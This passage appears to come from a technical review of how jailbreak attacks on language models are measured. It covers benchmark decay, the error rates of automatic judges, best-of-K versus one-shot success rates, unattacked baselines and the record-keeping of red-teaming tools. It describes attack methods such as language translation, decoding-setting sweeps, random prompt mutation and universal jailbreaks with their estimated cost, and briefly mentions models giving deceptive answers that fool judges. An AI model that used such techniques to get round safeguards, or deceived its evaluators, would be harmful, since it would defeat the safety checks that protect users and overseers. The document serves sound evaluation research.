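A benchmark's attacks usually become outdated faster than its behaviours, because a new attack can make an old harmful request work again. The website template in JailbreakBench worked on 90% of behaviours with Vicuna but on none with the GPT models. This was probably because OpenAI had blocked such a popular prompt, as Chao and colleagues suggest. HarmBench's behaviours were nearly two years old when Wang and colleagues used them, and EvoSynth still got Claude Haiku 4.5 to fulfil 74% of them.

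Behaviours are still subject to the dataset rot that garak's developers describe, in which training on public prompts makes a test less informative. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides the best available measurement. It tests guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts for a chatbot, and compares their accuracy on 1,300 public prompts, some from JailbreakBench, with their accuracy on 145 new prompts that the researchers wrote. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% on the public prompts to 24.1% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it dropped by 57.2 percentage points on the new prompts.

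The paper suggests that the guard models had overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because the prompts were in their training data. The large drop has at least one other possible cause. The public prompts were openly harmful, whereas the harm in the new ones was recognizable only from context. Some of the drop would therefore have occurred even if no developer had seen the public prompts. Separating the two causes would require testing with new prompts that are openly harmful.

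As with garak's stored attacks, a high success rate on an old benchmark clearly shows a weakness, but a low rate may only reflect earlier exposure to the test. Chao and colleagues hope developers will train models on JailbreakBench's artifacts. This may well make the models safer, but those prompts would then be of little use for testing them.

*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) calls for safety benchmarks that change over time. The non-profit FAR.AI describes a recent attempt in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, had a program recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyber attacks, and estimated how much an attacker would have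 to spend to find one.

Finding an attack that worked in every field they tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These results are consistent with OpenRT's near-perfect scores for EvoSynth, because the models are newer than those OpenRT tested and a universal jailbreak has to be reusable, whereas EvoSynth's successful prompts varied widely.

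A price is easier to interpret than an average over 35 attacks, because adding a weak attack lowers the average but not the price. The price still depends on the toolkit, and FAR.AI notes that an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models as the toolkit did. FAR.AI plans to add new models and attacks as they appear, and it withheld some attacks, which leaves developers less to train against. Outsiders can't rerun the withheld attacks, so they can't check the results as fully as they can with JailbreakBench's artifacts.

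## Deciding whether an attack worked

In OpenRT's experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged the results for 122,000 combinations of behaviour, attack and model, too many for people to read by hand. Most published success rates also come from an automatic judge. The judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive), which makes the target look less safe than it is, or miss a successful attack (a false negative), which makes the target look safer.

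### Four kinds of judge

A keyword rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it ignores context. Brokman and colleagues found that a rule in Giskard treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it missed a reply stating that the target was willing to produce unethical content. One of garak's rules searched for a role-play character's name followed by a colon, and missed a reply that had the name but no colon. Rules that search for refusal phrases more often make the opposite error and count even gibberish as a success.

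A trained classifier, such as HarmBench's classifier or Meta's Llama Guard, is a model built specifically to give verdicts. Anyone with the weights can rerun it years later and get the same results. It tends to make mistakes on replies unlike those it learned from, or when its training doesn't match the task. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that moderation classifiers check whether text is harmful, not whether it fulfills the request. They can therefore flag an insulting reply that answers nothing and miss a dangerous answer written in neutral language.

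A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge if given the request, the reply and a rubric (written criteria for the verdict). It handles context better but may misapply the criteria. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, from PyRIT, the target gave two answers, one refusing and one complying. The judge identified the harmful information but treated any refusal as a failed attack. In another example, from Giskard, a model-written requirement was that the application offer users a way to report problems. The target correctly refused to help hack a school's computers, but the judge marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't mention a reporting system.

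Tone can also affect these judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Some models refuse to judge harmful material, which is why Chao and colleagues rejected the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as a judge.

Human ratings are the standard for checking the other three methods, but they are slow and expensive to collect. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 replies, or about $1.84 per reply. With their automatic judge, they could run a dozen attacks on 313 harmful requests and score the results for less than $1.

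Human labellers also disagree, and they may not know enough about the subject. The labellers for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) were experienced red teamers but not specialists in the fields they tested, which included biology and explosives. They could tell whether a reply looked like a full answer, but they probably couldn't always tell whether it was correct.

### Testing judges against human labels

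To choose a judge for JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested six candidates on 300 examples. Of these, 200 were jailbreak prompts with the targets' replies, and 100 were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak examples, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positive rate | False negative rate |
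| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These rates imply that 110 of the 300 examples were real successes. A judge that labeled every attack a failure would have been right 63% of the time, more often than the keyword rule. The original Llama Guard had the fewest false positives but missed most of the successful attacks. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B differ by one example. Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its weights are public, whereas OpenAI could change or withdraw GPT-4.

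HarmBench's classifier did much better in its developers' own test, where it agreed with human labels on 93.2% of about 600 replies. That figure is probably too high, because Mazeika and colleagues adjusted GPT-4's instructions until GPT-4 did well on those same replies, then trained the classifier to reproduce GPT-4's labels. The test sets also differ. JailbreakBench's includes 100 harmless requests, and many of the classifier's errors in that test were false positives on them. The classifier checks whether a reply carries out the requested behaviour, so it may well count a helpful answer to an innocent question as a successful attack. This matters less in HarmBench, where every request is harmful.

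Mazeika and colleagues also tried several judges on three kinds of unusual reply. In the first, the target refuses and then complies anyway, which should count as a success. The others are a random harmless paragraph and an answer to a different harmful request, both of which should count as failures. The table shows how often each judge was right:

| Judge | Refuses, then complies | Harmless paragraph | Answers another harmful request |
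| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword rule | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| GPTFuzzer's classifier | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The keyword rule counted 72% of the harmless paragraphs as jailbreaks. Such weaknesses matter more when developers optimise against a judge, because an attack can raise its score by producing replies that the judge misclassifies. Mazeika and colleagues therefore supply a second classifier, trained from a different model, for use inside attacks, and keep the main one for the final evaluation. JailbreakBench bars submitted attacks and defences from using its judge.

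### Errors in four scanners

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research measured how often the judges built into complete tools were wrong. They tested garak 0.9.0.14, Giskard 2.14.4, PyRIT 0.2.2 and CyberSecEval, a test suite from Meta that focuses on insecure and malicious code. They ran about 5,000 adversarial prompts against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, and labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand.

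All four tools made notable errors. Garak's judges were the worst, with an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks, which corresponds to a 26% margin of error in the tool's reported success rate. That margin came from prompts meant to draw biased or offensive text from Command R. Garak reported a success rate of only 23% on those prompts, so the result could not show whether the model had a small problem or a large one.

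The judges in PyRIT and Giskard, which mostly use language models, were more reliable on average. The exact ranking is doubtful, however, because some of the published margins are implausibly small. For garak's gradient-based attacks, the margins run from 0.05% to 0.2%, but the researchers labelled only 60 prompts in that category, so a single error would give a margin of 1.7%. They may have printed fractions as percentages, so that 0.2% means 20%. Several of PyRIT's margins are just as small.

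Brokman and colleagues left out replies where it was unclear whether the attack had worked. A judge is most likely to misclassify those replies, so the real error rates were probably higher than the measured ones.

These versions date from the second half of 2024. Since then, garak, Giskard and PyRIT have all changed a good deal, so the old figures aren't a sound basis for choosing between the current tools. Brokman and colleagues' main proposal, which is less dated, is that a scanner shouldn't qualify as a test for a type of attack unless its judge reaches a minimum accuracy on that type, however many prompts the scanner contains.

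### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

Judges also differ in what they count as success. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 often answered, but mostly with vacuous or incoherent text. One of the original examples appeared to show the start of bomb-making instructions, yet the full replies contained nothing anyone could act on.

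In an empty jailbreak, a model agrees to a request it should refuse but doesn't give a useful answer. Suppose a public library's chatbot is supposed to withhold the endings of books, and a reader sends it an encoded request for the ending of *The Lighthouse Ledger*. The chatbot agrees, then writes three muddled sentences about guilt and the sea. The safeguard has failed, but the response doesn't reveal the culprit.

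StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, gives credit only for a useful answer. A language model first decides whether the target refused. It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the reply is, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here, refused is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the muddled spoiler is rated 1 for being specific and 2 for being convincing, these ratings become 0 and 0.25, and the score is 0.125. A rule that searches for refusal phrases would give it a score of 1.

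Souly and colleagues compared judges using the 1,361 human ratings, which covered 17 attacks. Scores range from 0 to 1, and bias in the table is the judge's average score minus the human average. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labellers' ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
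| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with a rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT as a trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The refusal rule overestimated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order, so choosing an attack at random would have worked better than using the rule. HarmBench's classifier had almost no bias, even though it counts a model's failed attempt at a harmful task as a success. HarmBench does exclude vague or very short answers, which may explain why the two standards gave similar results here.

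Souly and colleagues suspected that some attacks make the target less capable as well as more compliant. They tested this on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so any drop in its score must come from worse answers. The attacks that best overcame refusals in ordinary models tended to lower Dolphin's scores. These attacks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions.

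Jailbreaks can still be harmful. PAIR and a persuasion-based attack produced good answers, and an attacker who used the best of the 37 attacks for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models in the main experiment.

A usefulness score still depends on the wording of the rubric. In the version that *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, a judge that can't decide between a 4 and a 5 has to give the 5. The judge must also be able to recognise a good answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites 2025 work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that respond to harmful requests with deceptive answers. These sound harmful enough to fool a judge, so a wrong answer can still count as a success.

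### Recent tests of judges

Mu compared six judges in September 2026 on two sets of human-labelled replies. JADES was the most accurate, agreeing with the labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. It breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%. Judges that gave one overall verdict did worse, and Mu concludes that a more structured rubric helps.

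Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying model, which makes the comparison between rubrics fairer but means that JailbreakBench's rubric ran without the Llama model that Chao and colleagues chose for it. The developers of JADES built the first set of replies, which may reflect their own idea of success, but JADES also came first on the set that a rival's developers built.

Accuracy can be misleading when most attacks fail. In the second set, only 73 of the 330 attacks succeeded, so a judge that always answered "failure" would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's rubric was 85.5% accurate, but Mu's other figures imply that 30 of the 85 replies it counted as successes were failures.

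*A Coin Flip for Safety* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its researchers attacked four open models, and people labelled 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's trained classifier had flagged as harmful. The researchers then gave a balanced sample, half harmful and half harmless, to four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

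The result is less surprising given how the researchers selected the replies. StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and at least one judge had wrongly flagged each harmless reply in the sample. On an ordinary mixture of replies, the same judges would probably score higher. HarmBench's classifier, the only one of the four that Mu also tested, agreed with 88.3% of the labels in Mu's first set. The low figure still matters for attacks that search for a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N, which repeatedly tries random changes to a prompt, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in this experiment. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, independently each time, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies, and the attack will count as a success even if the target never complied.

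Even recent judges can disagree widely. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. For two of the target models, the attack success rates they gave differed by about 30%, and a company could legitimately report either figure.

Error rates also vary by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* combined three automatic judges, which together agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 attempts. The combined judge missed 11.4% of the real successes in cyber security but 33% of those in biology. If 30% of attacks on a model succeeded in both fields, this judge would find about 27% in cyber security and 20% in biology, not counting false positives, and the model would wrongly seem safer in biology.

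### How judge errors change a success rate

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge catches a share of the real successes, called the true positive rate or TPR, and these contribute TPR × *a* to the reported rate. The remaining attacks, a share of 1 − *a*, failed. The judge wrongly counts some of them as successes, at the false positive rate or FPR, which adds FPR × (1 − *a*). The expected attack success rate is therefore

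expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

The false positive rate matters most when a model is fairly safe, because most attacks fail and each failed attack could be wrongly counted as a success. With the keyword rule's error rates from the JailbreakBench test, measured attack success rates would range only from 64%, for a model that resists every attack, to 91%, for one that resists none.

Suppose the library is choosing between two chatbots and runs the same 1,000 attacks on each. Each chatbot gives in 100 times, a true success rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90 of those successes. Chatbot A refuses in one blunt sentence, and the judge wrongly counts 2% of its refusals as successes. Chatbot B discusses the setting and characters at length before declining, and the judge wrongly counts 12% of its refusals as successes.

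| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes that the judge catches | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Failed attacks that it counts as successes | 18 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
| Reported success rate | 10.8% | 19.8% |
| True success rate | 10% | 10% |

Chatbot B looks almost twice as easy to attack, although the two are equally safe. The library might reject it for being polite.

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still report different success rates for them when the true rates are the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true success rate is 50% on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 46% for the first system, where it misses more successful attacks, and 60% for the second, where it counts more failed attacks as successes.

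Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that two different judges often misclassified as compliance, while other models rarely caused this error. Attacks can also cause judging errors. In one experiment, a judge counted replies as successful jailbreaks when they contained only technical markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and the researchers had to filter those replies out. An attack that often breaks the target's output in this way would look stronger than it is.

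### Correcting the rate with labelled replies

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula also works in reverse:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For chatbot B, this gives (0.198 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.12) = 0.10, the true rate. The calculation for chatbot A also gives 0.10.

A judge's error rates have to come from the replies under test. In JailbreakBench, the Llama 3 70B judge scored PAIR's success rate against Llama 2 as 0%. Correcting that figure with the judge's published error rates gives a true success rate of −14%, which is impossible. The published false positive rate came partly from harmless requests chosen to be confusing, whereas Llama 2's refusals were evidently easy to recognise. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target and each kind of attack.

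The library can also correct the result without working out the two error rates. The judge flagged 198 of chatbot B's replies as successes and 802 as failures. The library's staff read a random 100 from each group. They find 45 real successes among the flagged replies and one among the rest. The corrected estimate is

0.198 × 0.45 + 0.802 × 0.01 = 0.097

or 9.7%, close to the true 10%. At the price that Souly and colleagues paid, labelling these 200 replies would cost about $370.

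*A Coin Flip for Safety* checks only the flagged replies, then multiplies the reported rate by the share of them that are truly harmful. For chatbot B, the result would be 8.9%. This method avoids reading the unflagged replies, most of which are refusals, and it removes the false positives. But it doesn't account for successful attacks that the judge missed, so it would be a poor correction for a judge that misses a third of the successful attacks in biology.

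The unflagged replies also account for most of the uncertainty. One success in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of up to about 5%, and 5% of 802 replies would be another 40 successes. The library should therefore spend more of its labelling budget on the unflagged group, even though staff will mostly read refusals.

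## When two success rates can be compared

Two success rates can measure different things even if the judges make no mistakes. One tester might report the share of replies that give away a novel's ending, and another the share of novels whose ending is given away at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons have this problem, and they set two conditions for a sound comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

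The group's earlier position was stricter. In a workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova et al. (2024) held that testers generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems.

### The analogy with a medical trial

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the conditions with an imaginary trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard one. These figures are facts about the patients in the trial. A doctor treating other people has to use the figures as estimates of survival in a wider population, and a statistical test can show whether the difference might be due to chance. Calling the new treatment superior also requires considering its side effects and cost.

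Now suppose the researchers had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but comparing them would still be meaningless. No competent medical study would make this comparison, but Chouldechova and colleagues say that red-teaming studies commonly make similar ones.

Their remedy is to write down a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test set represents, and what the attacker can do. For the library's chatbot, success might mean a reply that identifies the culprit, the population might be every detective novel in the catalogue, and the attacker might be an ordinary reader who sends up to ten messages. The definition of success has to be sensible as well as precise. If a tester defined an unsafe reply as one containing the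 word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

The paper's main case is Generation Exploitation, an attack Huang and colleagues published in 2023. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how the target picks each word. One of these is the temperature, which makes the choice more random when it is raised. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

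The attack with the 0.89 success rate generated eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model chose the most promising reply, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. GCG, with a success rate of 0.31, ran its search for 500 steps and used the final string to generate one reply. The 0.89 is therefore roughly a best-of-392 rate and the 0.31 a one-shot rate.

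Suppose each reply to a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *K* replies fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

best-of-*K* success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. The table gives the result for other values:

| Success per reply | Best of 10 | Best of 50 | Best of 392 |
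| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 100.0% |

A request that works once in 1,000 replies would reach 32% with 392 replies, about what GCG scored with one.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked, though they don't claim that GCG would win. It would also be reasonable to compare the methods at equal computation instead of equal numbers of replies, since GCG tries a huge number of candidate strings during its search. Somebody with little computing power might well do better with 392 plain replies.

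Reporting a best-of-*K* rate is reasonable. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a response to the paper, calls it a valid threat model because attackers often get several tries. But comparing it with a one-shot rate is misleading unless the difference is stated.

Even success rates with the same name can measure different things. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one attempt works, while the GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the success rate of the single best template. Suppose the library's tester tries three role-play templates on ten novels. The first reveals the endings of novels 1 to 4, the second those of novels 4 to 7, and the third those of novels 8 and 9. The best template has a success rate of 40%, but at least one template works on 90% of the novels. The tester could call either figure Top-1. The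 40% is also somewhat inflated, because the tester chose the best template using the same novels that produced the score. Testing that template on new novels would give a better estimate of its general success rate.

### Same average, different best-of-K rate

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoding settings mattered as much as Huang and colleagues had thought. They sent 100 requests from the original study to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. For each request, they drew 49 replies under each of 51 settings, the original 49 and two with higher temperatures, which gave almost 250,000 replies per model.

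On the 13B model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Most of the apparent benefit of unusual settings therefore came from combining them with many attempts. This is less clear for the 7B model, whose one-shot rate rose more with temperature.

It may seem odd that one rate can rise while the other stays flat. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests, but it lifted others from practically zero to a small chance, and these changes roughly cancelled out in the average. Here is an invented example with 100 requests:

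| | Less random setting | More random setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 requests | Succeed every time | Succeed 80% of the time |
| The other 80 requests | Never succeed | Succeed 5% of the time |
| One-shot rate | 20% | 20% |
| Best-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |

For the same reason, nobody can reliably work out a one-shot rate from a published best-of-*K* rate. Promptfoo gives a formula for this, *p* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/*K*), but warns that it assumes independent and identical attempts. For Generation Exploitation's rate of 0.89, the formula gives a one-shot rate of about 0.6%, but Chouldechova and colleagues measured about 20% on the same model. The model's chance of complying evidently varied a great deal between requests. A tester who wants both rates has to calculate both from the individual replies.

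### The baseline that a new attack must beat

In 2024, Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts per request and counted a success if any attempt worked. For the baseline, they used a single reply to the unmodified request, so a jailbreak could beat it simply by having more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran Chu and colleagues' baseline with an equal number of attempts. They sent the study's 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the original comparison, and drew 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported a baseline of 31% for the same model, with one attempt per request.

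The best jailbreak in the original study, by Chu and colleagues, scored 0.88 on Llama 2, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The best score is five points higher than what an attacker could get by asking repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so they don't conclude that the jailbreak accounts for those five points. They expect the two judges to agree on most replies, but a small disagreement could explain the whole gap.

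Repeated sampling is the right baseline because it requires no skill. If a new attack needs 50 attempts and does no better than sending the plain request 50 times, its technique has added nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers who report a best-of-*K* rate for a new jailbreak to show that the jailbreak beats plain repetition. They suggest Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the request, as a stronger baseline.

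The 0.83 probably overstates how much real harm repetition can do. As with Best-of-N, every extra reply is another chance for the judge to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. High temperatures also tend to make text less coherent, so some of the successes may have been empty jailbreaks. The experiment also used a model from 2023, and repetition achieves little against a model that practically never complies with a plain request. These are reasons to measure the baseline again for each target and judge. The same judging errors would also inflate the success rate of a published jailbreak given 50 attempts.

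### Harmful requests that break no policy

A 31% success rate without any attack is suspiciously high for one of the safest models in a study. Across the models, this baseline rate went up to 52%, and in some categories, including adult content, it reached 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore read the requests. One request labelled harmful was for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which doesn't violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading.

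They checked each of the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. One request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving any details of the campaign. In the sample replies they examined, Llama 3 sometimes asked for more information. It refused the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

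Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and took it as evidence that jailbreaks defeat an explicit ban, but most of the requests did not really test the ban.

The 0.83 baseline came from the same 160 requests, so it has this fault too. Harmless requests also make attacks look more alike than they are. If 40 of the 160 were harmless and the model answered them all, every method would score at least 25%, and only the other 120 requests could distinguish a good attack from a useless one.

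Running the test set without any attack is an easy way to find the problem. If many requests succeed, somebody should read them before testing any jailbreaks. Promptfoo also recommends this check.

Comparisons between categories have a related weakness. Attacks on a model may succeed for 80% of adult-content requests and 30% of hate-speech requests because the adult-content requests are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if each set were a fair sample of what users send, since the rates would then measure how often the system misbehaves in each area in practice.

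Dataset rot can change what a test measures, so two success rates may not be comparable even if they come from identical procedures, such as those the research harnesses use. Rates from different procedures can sometimes be compared. For example, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada would need different prompts in English and French, and one definition of toxicity that suits both.

### What a toolkit should record

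Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Researchers usually can't fix a bad comparison afterwards without very detailed logs, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments. Promptfoo's developers, who turn published attacks into working software, report that they regularly can't reproduce a success rate without reconstructing details the paper left out.

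The paper's recommendations and Promptfoo's own checklist of nine questions suggest most of what a tool should save and a report should state:

- the budget, meaning the number of attempts per request, whether the attack stops at the first success, and the cost in calls or tokens
- the counting rule, including whether the rate is one-shot or best-of-*K*, and whether it averages over replies, requests or categories
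- the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, which moved HarmBench's success rates considerably
- the requests, the policy each one would break, and the success rate with no attack
- the judge, its instructions, and its error rates for each target and attack
- the exact version of the target and the date of the test
- the number of attempts without a verdict, and how the rate treats them
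- the uncertainty of the rate and the number of requests behind it

Promptfoo's questions don't cover the target's version or the uncertainty in the success rates. Both matter because a hosted model can change between two tests, and a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

Trial budgets can differ widely within a single report. In an example from Dreadnode's *Analytics & Reporting*, TAP uses 254 trials, Crescendo about 94 and another attack about 86. Ranking the three by success rate alone would favour TAP if its successes came mostly from the extra trials. Promptfoo therefore advises testers to report the median and 95th percentile of attempts before success, along with the cost per success. FAR.AI's price estimates avoid much of this problem.

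A success rate can also depend on how a tool counts attempts that end without a verdict. *Reading the report*, from the agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, gives an example with three successful attacks, two blocked attacks and one error. The tool reports a 60% success rate, with a note that the error is excluded. OpenRT counts a crashed attack as a failure, so it would report 50% for the same six attacks.

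### How garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo and Inspect compare

The documentation of the four tools covers much of this list, with different strengths:

| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | Replies per prompt, five by default | Depends on the attack, such as a maximum number of turns | Attempts per goal, set by the tester | Repeats per sample, with optional limits on tokens, cost and time |
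| Counting rule | Share of replies and best-of-*K* | Success, failure or undetermined for each attack | One-shot or best-of-*K*, depending on the configuration | Average by default, best-of-*K* on request |
| Judge | Threshold, and measured accuracy for some detectors | Scorer's identity, and measured accuracy for some scorers | Written pass and fail criteria | Scorers and their settings |
| Target | Name and optional random seed | Identifier and completion time | Name in the configuration | Name, generation settings and time of the run |
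| Uncertainty | 95% interval by default | Tester can calculate it from saved results | Tester can calculate it from saved results | Standard errors and several kinds of interval |

garak reports both the share of successful replies and hit@k, which avoids the confusion behind the 0.89 and 0.31. It always gives the best-of-*K* figure for the full number of replies. Some probes end conversations early, so prompts can have different numbers of replies, and garak then labels the figure *n*. Two figures labelled *n* may reflect different budgets. garak also excludes replies it cannot score from its totals and counts them separately. A tester can recalculate the confidence intervals from an old report without repeating the attacks.

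garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the developers measure detectors against labelled replies, though they haven't measured all of them. Some of the labels come from language models, so the accuracy figures may contain errors of their own.

According to documentation from before version 1.0, PyRIT saves each attack's objective, its outcome and the reason for that outcome, along with the last reply and its score. Microsoft's *pyrit.models.ScenarioResult* adds the identity of the target and the scorer for a whole scenario. Users can then group the results by attack. An attack's outcome can be success, failure or undetermined, so the success rate depends on whether undetermined attacks are counted. If 40 attacks produce 10 successes, 20 failures and 10 undetermined outcomes, the success rate is 25% of all attacks or 33% of those with a verdict. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) described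 a useful addition that prints the scorer's measured accuracy next to the attack results if someone has already evaluated that scorer.

Promptfoo leaves more of the work to the tester. Its guide shows how to run the same target once with no attack and once with 25 attempts per goal, and rightly recommends publishing both rates along with *K*. A user who skips the first run has no baseline.

Inspect has the most detailed records of the four. It writes a log for every run, and UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the versions of installed packages, the exact revision of the test's code, errors that led to a retry, and any early stopping. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that if somebody later corrects a verdict, the log keeps the original and can record who changed it and why.

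Inspect also lets the tester explicitly choose how to combine scores from several replies to the same request. If a request succeeds on one of five replies, the default rule averages the scores and gives 0.2. A rule that takes the highest score gives 1, and one that takes the most common score gives 0. All three are legitimate summaries, and the log records which one the tester chose.

UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no verdicts. It works better than the usual interval for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though the tester had proved the model safe, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 3.7%. Inspect can also widen an interval to allow for groups of similar requests, which tend to succeed or fail together.

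None of these records can show that a request labelled harmful really breaks a policy. A person still has to read the test set.

### One real failure needs no success rate

A red team may not be trying to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and they exempt red teaming that serves as an existence proof by finding examples of unexpected bad behaviour. If the camping shop's chatbot tells a customer where a neighbour's parcel is, one logged conversation is enough to justify a repair, however unusual the method that exposed the leak. The shop doesn't need to know whether it happens in 2% or 20% of conversations.

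The number of attempts matters again when the shop checks whether its repair worked. If the chatbot still leaks an address in 1% of conversations, a tester who tries 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing a leak. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%.

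## Turning published attacks into shared code

PyRIT and OpenRT each reimplement TAP from a paper, and their versions may be stronger or weaker than the original. A flaw in OpenRT's version could explain why TAP did worse than PAIR in OpenRT's results.

### Why a published attack is hard to rerun

Chao and colleagues name three obstacles: some researchers withhold their prompts, some keep their code closed, and some test commercial models that later change. JailbreakBench's artifacts help with withheld prompts, but only for submitted attacks. Some older prompts are harder to find because the public websites that collected them have gone offline.

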